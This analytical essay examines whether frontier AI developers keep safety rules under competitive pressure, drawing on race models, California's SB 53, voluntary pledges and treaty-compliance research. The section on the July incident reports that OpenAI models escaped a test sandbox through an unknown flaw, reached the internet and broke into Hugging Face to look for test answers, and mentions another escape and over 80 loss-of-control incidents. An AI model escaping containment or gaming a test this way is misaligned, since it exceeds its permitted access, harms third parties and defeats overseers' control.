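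The same argument can also serve as an appeal to higher loyalty. AI developers mostly break no law by racing, so the rule they break is usually their own, such as Amodei's view that building too fast is reckless. A developer can set that rule aside for the sake of democracy or humanity and still think of itself as the responsible one. Sykes and Matza were interested in what a justification does, whether or not it is valid, and a true argument can quiet doubts as well as a false one. This one is unusually durable because it applies as long as anyone less careful is in the race. It also easily turns from a reason to take part into a reason to go fast. Some company policies include the argument as a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a safeguard if rivals lack it.

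### Testing the argument on the November proposals

To judge whether executives believe their justifications, we can look at what they are prepared to give up. A developer that sincerely fears a careless rival should support enforceable rules that also bind itself, since those would remove the problem. It should accept some sacrifices before the rules take effect. It should also be able to say what would make it stop, in terms that outsiders can check.

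Amodei's November essay proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and industry-wide control over the pace of progress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the government could block commercial releases and internal training. Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation" by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single defector could endanger the public. These rules would bind Anthropic, which counts in his favour. But asking for a law carries little risk if it is unlikely to pass, and Stanton quotes a Columbia professor who expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation of AI.

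Anthropic has accepted some delays. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The gap could mean that Anthropic demands less of itself than it thinks safety requires. We would also expect this gap from a sincere company, because rivals can catch up if it waits alone but not if everyone has to wait.

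Amodei's condition for stopping is harder to check. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI cannot be built safely, but the people making that judgement would lose a great deal by stopping. Embedded evaluators could help if they were free to publish what they found. Anthropic has also promised to extend the current delay if it is not satisfied with its security in January, but it will make that judgement itself too.

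On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that labs would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. That would bind OpenAI too, but a company gives up little under such an agreement until its rivals join. OpenAI paused its own training earlier in the year, but only after its models had broken into another company's systems. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

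AI companies can no longer easily say that their American rivals would refuse to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September. Eleven weeks later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord signed at the White House. Amodei says that companies would find some forms of coordination legally difficult without government support. The fear of authoritarian rivals remains, but it justifies only enough speed to stay ahead of them. If the nearest such rival were six months behind, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of the lead.

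### The critics

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but makers of small custom models cannot. This is a problem for the first test, because a company may welcome a rule that binds it if the rule hurts competitors more. A $20 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 40% for one that earns $50 million. The objection is weaker if the law covers only frontier developers, as Amodei proposes, though new ones would still find it harder to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A general slowdown might therefore protect its position.

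Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, and Anthropic has since slowed down a little without it. But the question doesn't answer Amodei's point about defectors, because one company's restraint can't protect the public from another company's model.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led a very different attack on Anthropic the day before the company sold shares to the public in November. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and trying to amass power "in the name of the greater good". This comes close to accusing the company of neutralization by higher loyalty. The more than 1,000 signatories include Nobel laureates and well-known safety researchers,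 but also people who run other AI companies and might gain if Anthropic lost its reputation for safety.

If the charge about weakened pledges is right, it is more serious than the charge of hypocrisy, because Anthropic would have relaxed its own rules when they became expensive. The world might still be safer with Anthropic in the lead than with a competitor, and the statement does not try to settle that question. Amodei replies in effect that the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Outsiders will find the next such choice easier to judge because Anthropic now has public shareholders. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that those shareholders paid more than $81 billion for their shares. A longer delay in January would cost them money.

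## Whether these motives hold for AI developers in a race

In the extended condition, a firm complies when

g ≤ p × (F + R) + m.

A frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) mainly gains time by breaking a safety rule. If a new model will earn $50 million a day until a better one replaces it, the developer earns an extra $1 billion by skipping a 20-day safety test. The gain is larger if some customers would have switched to a rival during those 20 days.

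A race also weakens the reasons to comply. Developers hide their methods from rivals, which also hides them from outsiders who might notice a violation, so the chance of detection (p) falls. If the law sets a fixed maximum for the penalty (F), that maximum does not rise with the stakes. The reputational loss (R) shrinks if customers care more about having the best model than about how the company tested it. Managers' moral reluctance to break the rules (m) weakens if they see rivals cheat unpunished, or persuade themselves that a less careful company would otherwise win.

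### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

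A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e, called enmity, measures how much the team dislikes a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the cut gains the team xse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which costs it x/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

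s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it worries less about the disaster its own AI might cause.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
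|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them raise the danger. Less obviously, so does more information about which team is ahead. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and one that knows it is ahead can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can overtake it by choosing just under 0.2, for an average payoff of about 0.2. Letting the leader win gives the second team 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), also 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose any more safety, the second team would try to overtake. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader could choose a safety level of just 0.2.

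AI developers are closest to the last column, because they publish test results for their new models. They can't easily unlearn what they know about each other's capabilities, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that they could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging into joint projects. The danger also depends on how much a team gains by taking risks. If μ is 4 instead of 1, capability matters much more than skimping on safety, and the chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1 fall to 0%, 8% and 23%.

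### Why a fixed sense of duty is outbid

The model leaves out penalties and felt duty, but they are easy to add to the version in which teams know nothing. Suppose that giving up all its safety would cost a team d, whether or not it wins, and that giving up part of it would cost a proportionate part of d. The cost could be guilt or an expected penalty. The teams now stop cutting at

s = μ × (1/n + d) / e.

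With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, a d of 0.1 raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.3.

In the model, d is what a team would lose by abandoning safety, as a fraction of what winning is worth. If winning is worth $100 billion and the team's leaders would give up $10 billion out of a sense of duty to avoid abandoning safety, d is 0.1 and the safety level is 0.3. If the prize grows to $1 trillion and they would still give up only $10 billion, d falls to 0.01 and the safety level to 0.21, almost as low as if they felt no duty at all. If the loss came instead from a penalty or a damaged reputation, and grew in proportion to the prize, d would stay at 0.1 and the safety level at 0.3.

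Unlike a fixed duty, losses that depend on a firm's value can therefore grow with the stakes, but only up to a point, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose that winning would make a company ten times as valuable, and that skipping a test raises its chance of winning by five percentage points. The expected gain is 45% of the company's present value. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected loss is only 10% of that value, even if getting caught would cost the company everything it is worth.

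### What one careful company can achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which three labs advance from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule held all three to a pace chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%.

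The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition in the model until the labs raced at the assumed speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts, and the comparison between policies is more useful. If one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway and the public gets only part of the benefit. A company that holds back out of duty may therefore lose its lead without making the world much safer, which gives its managers a respectable reason to stop holding back. Making every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only to 53.6%.

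Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries at once, because none could then get ahead. This is consistent with the older model's finding that information is dangerous, because teams in that model learn how far ahead their rivals are but don't get the rivals' technology.

### SB 53 and its small penalties

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a good test of whether developers obey rules that carry small penalties. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, a developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously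 injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publish a report with each new model. It must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models. A developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a promise in the framework becomes too expensive to keep, the developer can often rewrite it instead of breaking it.

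SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on their reports. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, though a separate California law already protected employees who report illegal conduct. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protection.

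Legislators weakened the penalties too. An earlier version of the bill set a maximum of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, the maximum is now $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Even if the state were certain to catch the developer, it would have to prove 1,000 violations to cancel out a $1 billion gain from skipping a test.

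### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework required safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have applied them.

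OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on substitute tests because it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

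Both sides were arguing about a text OpenAI had written. A company that drafts its own rule can leave room for a favourable reading, and a court may hesitate to punish it for choosing that reading. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said the company had not published them for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, this violation would be much easier to prove, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

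### The July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting the test environment to the outside. They moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI tools. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

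SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers the gap a mistake.

OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, perhaps from a sense of duty, but an entirely self-interested company might have done the same. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and published an account on 16 July, days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Because Hugging Face was already investigating, OpenAI risked someone else revealing its part in the attack. The day before it acknowledged responsibility, OpenAI had also disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from a test and posted on GitHub,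 a site for sharing code. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed such escapes, and KQED points out that other developers' silence does not mean they have had none.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, but the number suggests that a company's announcements are a poor guide to how many incidents it has had.

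The complaint's first page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so a developer's legal risk can exceed SB 53's $1 million maximum. The state also wants an injunction, and a court order that delayed training by a few weeks could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. But this lawsuit followed an attack on another company, which made the problem impossible to hide. A skipped test that led to no visible harm would probably not have attracted the same attention.

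### Asking for a stricter law

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already been strengthening its security, and said this work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

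David Sacks objected to Amodei's plan on the grounds that big companies can absorb such costs more easily, and the same objection applies here. The chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought such safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI had made the same argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. We would expect the proposal from a sincere company that needs reassurance that its rivals will be careful too, but also from a selfish one that wants to slow them down.

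### Promises to the White House

Developers have made many promises that no law enforces. In 2023 and 2024, 16 technology companies signed eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting the models' limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 specific actions and looked for public evidence, up to December 2024, that each company had taken them.

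The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed last, scored 13%. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it, and eleven companies scored zero.

The low score may partly reflect secrecy, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company may reasonably keep quiet about how it protects its model weights from theft. Some of the 16 companies also develop few or no models, so they have few weights to protect. Scores could also be too high, because a published policy counted as evidence even if nobody at the company followed it. The scores therefore measure visible compliance, and the researchers recommend that companies make future commitments in a form that outsiders can verify.

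OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made a second set of promises on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets out four layers of safety controls, with audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", so it relies on a sense of duty and on reputation. Gan notes that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Audits may make each lab more careful, but in Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because a lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

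### Weakened pledges and competitor clauses

A promise to stop is the hardest one for a developer to keep. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to specified danger levels. Some cited what rivals were doing. Anthropic made its change in February, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the institute wants it to restore the old commitment.

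The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several experts on the institute's panel share its concerns. These views may well have affected the grades, the highest of which was a C+ for Anthropic. Any such effect matters less for the finding about pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

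OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must publicly disclose the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

A clause that releases a developer from a safeguard as soon as any other developer drops it makes restraint depend on the least careful company in the race. Suppose five developers each have a 90% chance of keeping an expensive safeguard if they ignore one another. On average, 4.5 of them will keep it. If all five have such a clause and use it, the chance that any of them keeps the safeguard is 0.9^5, or 59%.

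Clauses that let a company withdraw a safety promise if its rivals lack comparable safeguards have a reasonable defence. If one company's restraint achieves little, as in Gan's model, an unconditional promise may only let a less responsible rival take the lead. A company may also promise more if it knows it can withdraw. But the company itself judges whether its rivals' safeguards are comparable, usually without being able to see them, and it profits from deciding that they are not.

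The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The timing suggests that even weakly enforced laws can get developers to produce documents. Pledges to pause became weaker over the same period, and the laws may help explain this too, because a company legally required to follow its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. But the companies also have more to lose by pausing than they did before, which could explain the weaker pledges as well, and the Institute's Index does not provide a way to separate these explanations.

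### The EU code of practice

European law allows much larger fines. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer that earns $20 billion a year, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. That is still less than the $1 billion gain from skipping the test, even if the company were certain to be caught.

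Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice published in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta expanded its safety framework anyway, so the law may matter more to it than the voluntary code. A signature is poor evidence of compliance. Signatories have to send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, which can easily notice a missing document. The office would find it much harder to tell whether a company had assessed a model's risks during training or had filled in the report afterwards.

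### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI has also accepted some costly delays. In August it paused some internal work on Astra after it came to think the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in safety tests. SB 53 did not set those standards, so the law's $1 million penalty can hardly explain the decision.

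This is better evidence of restraint than a pledge, because the company gave up something valuable in the middle of a race. But by then it had other reasons to be careful. California had opened a formal investigation in August. Its attorney general served a subpoena on the company on 29 September, the day after the Reuters report (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states wanted answers about the July attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Another incident involving a model that had failed its tests would have been very expensive, so fear of penalties and lost reputation could explain the decision as well as duty could.

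The sacrifice was also fairly small. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks that month. In Gan's model, the coordinated pace adds more than four years. Developers' sense of duty may be strong enough for them to accept a delay of weeks but far too weak for them to accept losing the race.

### Duties outsiders can see and duties they can't

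How well each motive works for AI developers depends largely on who could notice a violation:

| Duty | Who could notice a violation |
|---|---|
| Publishing a framework or a report on a new model | Anyone |
| Applying promised safeguards before a release | Outsiders in part, by comparing documents; staff |
| Reporting an incident | Victims, if there are any; staff |
| Limiting training or internal use | Staff, and regulators if someone tells them |

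Small legal penalties are probably enough to get developers to publish required reports. A report might cost a few hundred thousand dollars to prepare, and a group with no official powers can spot a missing one within days. Since the chance of being caught (p) is close to one and the gain from not publishing (g) is this small, even a $1 million fine can be enough. The same fine does almost nothing to enforce a limit on training, where p may be close to zero and g may be in the billions of dollars.

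Reputation should protect customers better than it protects the public. A business that lets AI agents into its computer systems has a selfish reason to avoid a developer whose agents have attacked another company, but much less reason to leave a developer over a neglected risk that would fall on everyone equally. Investors do not seem to punish weakened pledges much either, since the Center for AI Safety's accusations did not stop Anthropic's share sale.

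Of these motives, only a sense of duty works without an observer, so it matters most for rules that firms can break without being seen. It is also the motive that a race weakens most, because the growing prize outweighs it and developers can use their rivals' behaviour as an excuse. A developer that thinks its rivals are dangerous can even cut its own precautions out of concern for safety, to stop them from winning.

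Compliance staff could make up for some of this by setting up procedures to carry out a company's promises, provided that someone can stop a release or a training run. That power often lies with executives, who are under the most pressure to continue. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes.

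Neighbours can delay a data centre but can't see what a company trains in it. Employees can, so they are the main check on whether a company meets duties that outsiders can't observe. But the staff letters mostly asked governments to act, and an employee who reports a skipped test still risks her career. Reassurance that rivals obey the same rules would also encourage compliance, but someone has to check those rivals. A developer can read its competitors' frameworks, but it can't know whether they stopped a training run when they said they would.

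## Whether states have comparable motives

Governments could slow a race between AI developers by signing a treaty, but the governments would then have to comply, and nobody can fine a state as the EU can fine a company. States seem to keep most of their treaties, even though those that break one rarely face military or economic sanctions. The legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations meet almost all of their obligations "almost all of the time".

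This resembles the Harrington paradox, but there is even less evidence for it. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, note that nobody seems to have tested Henkin's claim and that it would be hard to know what to count. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990 but did not invade Turkey or Jordan. A researcher could record that as two violations or as decades of compliance at two borders.

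### Unclear rules, weak governments and easy promises

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with treaties. They argue that officials have too little time to keep recalculating the costs and benefits of every treaty, so they follow the rules unless someone makes a strong case for breaking them. Negotiators have also usually spent years fitting the text to their countries' interests.

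On this view, states seldom breach a treaty on purpose. Sometimes the text is unclear. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, and the Soviets put some of theirs up to 400 kilometres from the border. In other cases a government lacks the means to comply. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to do so. If this account is right, clearer drafting and technical help should do more good than punishment.

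Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, object that states choose which treaties to sign, so they may comply because their treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. They compare such states to a school orchestra that stops rehearsing, which may still play as accurately as before if it switches to easier music. They define the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it.

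In one model, two states that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. A cut of 5% holds if each state would respond to cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishments. Even the threat of never cooperating again cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

The history of arms control gives this argument some support. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, let both sides keep the land-based missile launchers they had or were building, and the second would have allowed nuclear arsenals to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members cheated. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%.

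The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles is a harder case, because it was deep and had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues suggest that such agreements may look deeper than they were, since the Soviet system soon disappeared. But both sides agreed to the treaty four years before the Soviet collapse. It also gave each side the right to inspect the other's bases, which may have partly substituted for penalties.

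Each account may be right about different treaties. Confusion and incapacity probably explain most breaches of an easy treaty, because states gain little by cheating on it. A limit on AI would be a deep treaty, one that requires a large change in behavior, for any state that would otherwise build the technology as fast as it could.

### What a signature changes

To find out whether a treaty changes what states do, we need to know how the same states would have behaved without it. Suppose 50 governments favour open markets and comply with a rule 90% of the time, while another 50 do not favour them and comply 30% of the time. If 40 of the first group sign a treaty and only ten of the second do, signatories will comply 78% of the time and non-signatories 42%, even if the treaty has no effect.

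Researchers have debated this problem using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreement. A country that accepts Article VIII promises to let its residents buy foreign currency to pay for imports and other current expenses, such as interest on foreign loans. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF rarely punishes violations.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. After adjusting for trade shocks, growth and other economic conditions, Simmons estimated that a typical uncommitted country had an 87% chance of restricting payments, compared with 69% for a committed one. The difference reached 27 percentage points two years after a country lifted its restrictions and almost disappeared after six years.

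But the IMF usually urges a country to accept Article VIII only after the country has removed most of its restrictions. Von Stein (2005) reanalyzed the same data in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* and found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the years before they signed. In the last four of those years, their conduct was statistically indistinguishable from that of existing signatories.

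The reanalysis also allowed for unmeasured causes, such as a government's commitment to open markets, that might lead a country both to sign and to comply. It estimated who signs, how signatories behave and how other countries behave in one linked model. In that model, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect later. Von Stein therefore suggests that Article VIII mainly screens countries, because qualifying for it takes so much effort that governments unlikely to comply don't try.

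Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain those that join. A government may even remove restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement that came before it. They also ran the new model with and without its correction for unmeasured causes:

| Years since last restriction | Effect of signing, without the correction | With the correction |
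|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 points | 9.8 points |
| 1 | 16.4 points | 12.9 points |
| 2 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |

The correction itself makes only a modest difference. Most of the drop from Simmons's 27 points came from adjusting differently for the time since a country last had restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and found effects close to the original ones.

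Signing therefore probably makes governments somewhat more likely to comply in the first year or two, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Most of these countries were also willing participants, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain states tempted to leave it.

### Reputation among states

Simmons thinks countries complied with Article VIII mainly to keep the confidence of investors and traders. Countries that an investment-risk firm rated highly for the rule of law were much less likely to break their commitment. Moving from one standard deviation below the average rating to one above it lowered the chance of a violation by 45 percentage points. Borrowing from the IMF did not improve compliance, so IMF pressure is an unlikely explanation.

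A country was also much more likely to violate Article VIII if others in its region did. Investors may excuse a breach when neighbouring countries commit the same one. This resembles the reassurance that managers want from seeing their rivals punished. But neighbouring countries may also share economic troubles that Simmons's controls missed.

People need a selfish reason to punish a state for a breach, just as they do with a firm. A foreign supplier loses money when a government blocks payments, so it has good reason to avoid that country. A bank that lends to a government has much less reason to care whether the government has broken a promise about AI safety.

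It is also unclear how far a state's bad reputation on one subject affects its reputation on others. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that states have several reputations, so a government that neglects an environmental treaty may still be a trusted military ally. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, built in clear breach of the ABM treaty, suggests that the damage can be limited even within one subject. American officials complained for years and made progress on later arms agreements conditional on a solution, but they never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and the Soviets eventually agreed to remove the radar. Unlike a firm's customers, who can buy elsewhere, the United States could not choose a different nuclear rival.

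### Audiences and courts at home

Voters, legislators and judges can sometimes hold their own government to a treaty when foreigners cannot. Xinyuan Dai has studied how domestic enforcement can work where a treaty has no formal penalties. In the 1980s, for example, the US Congress insisted that the Reagan administration's missile-defence research stay within a strict reading of the ABM treaty.

Simmons found that democracy made little or no difference to compliance with Article VIII once the rule of law was taken into account. This suggests that voters were not the main reason states complied. Voters may not notice a currency restriction, or may welcome one if it protects their jobs.

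Courts enforce treaties less reliably than ordinary regulation. In 1971 Congress allowed American companies to import chrome from white-ruled Rhodesia, in breach of US duties under the UN Charter. A federal appeals court held the next year that Congress may override a treaty and that the other branches can do nothing about it. International courts generally need the accused state's consent to hear a case. During the Cold War the International Court of Justice decided about one contested case a year, according to an earlier review by Simmons. The European Union is an exception because its members have made its law part of their own, which lets private citizens rely on it in national courts.

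### Legitimacy and legal routine

The political scientist Ian Hurd argued in 1999 that states, like people, obey rules because of coercion, self-interest or a belief that the rule is legitimate. His main example was that strong states usually respect weak neighbours' borders even when they could take territory. Hurd thinks this is because their leaders have come to see the rule as right. But conquest is expensive and may bring in other countries, so self-interest would lead to much of the same restraint. Records of firms' violations have the same weakness as evidence, because duty and penalties often give firms reasons to act in the same way.

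A manager can accept a regulator as legitimate partly because it also has authority over the firm's rivals. No comparable authority governs the great powers. A treaty may also seem unfair to states that join late. India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that preserved the current leaders' advantage could meet the same objection.

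The legal staff of a foreign or defence ministry is the closest counterpart to a firm's compliance department. In a 1997 article, the lawyer Harold Koh described how governments, companies and campaigners argue over what an international rule means until they agree on an interpretation. Officials then write that interpretation into domestic law and procedures, and obeying it becomes routine.

A special legal unit in the Pentagon checked each planned missile-defence test against detailed internal rules to make sure it complied with the ABM treaty. Chayes and Chayes believe the staff applied these rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and some devices passed only because of design limits that an outsider could not necessarily see. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. An honest legal department can keep its own government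 within the law without reassuring a rival. Similarly, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had followed a safety framework it had written itself.

### Oil tankers

Oil tankers used to fill their empty tanks with seawater after delivering their cargo, to keep the ships steady on the return voyage. The water mixed with the remaining oil, and crews pumped the mixture into the sea before loading again. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil they could discharge.

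In a 1994 study, Ronald Mitchell compared the legal limits on oil discharges from ships with a later rule. The limits largely failed because captains far from land could pump out oil unseen, and officials who later found a slick could seldom prove which ship had left it. Downs and colleagues, who discuss the study, report discharges of three to 30 times the legal limit.

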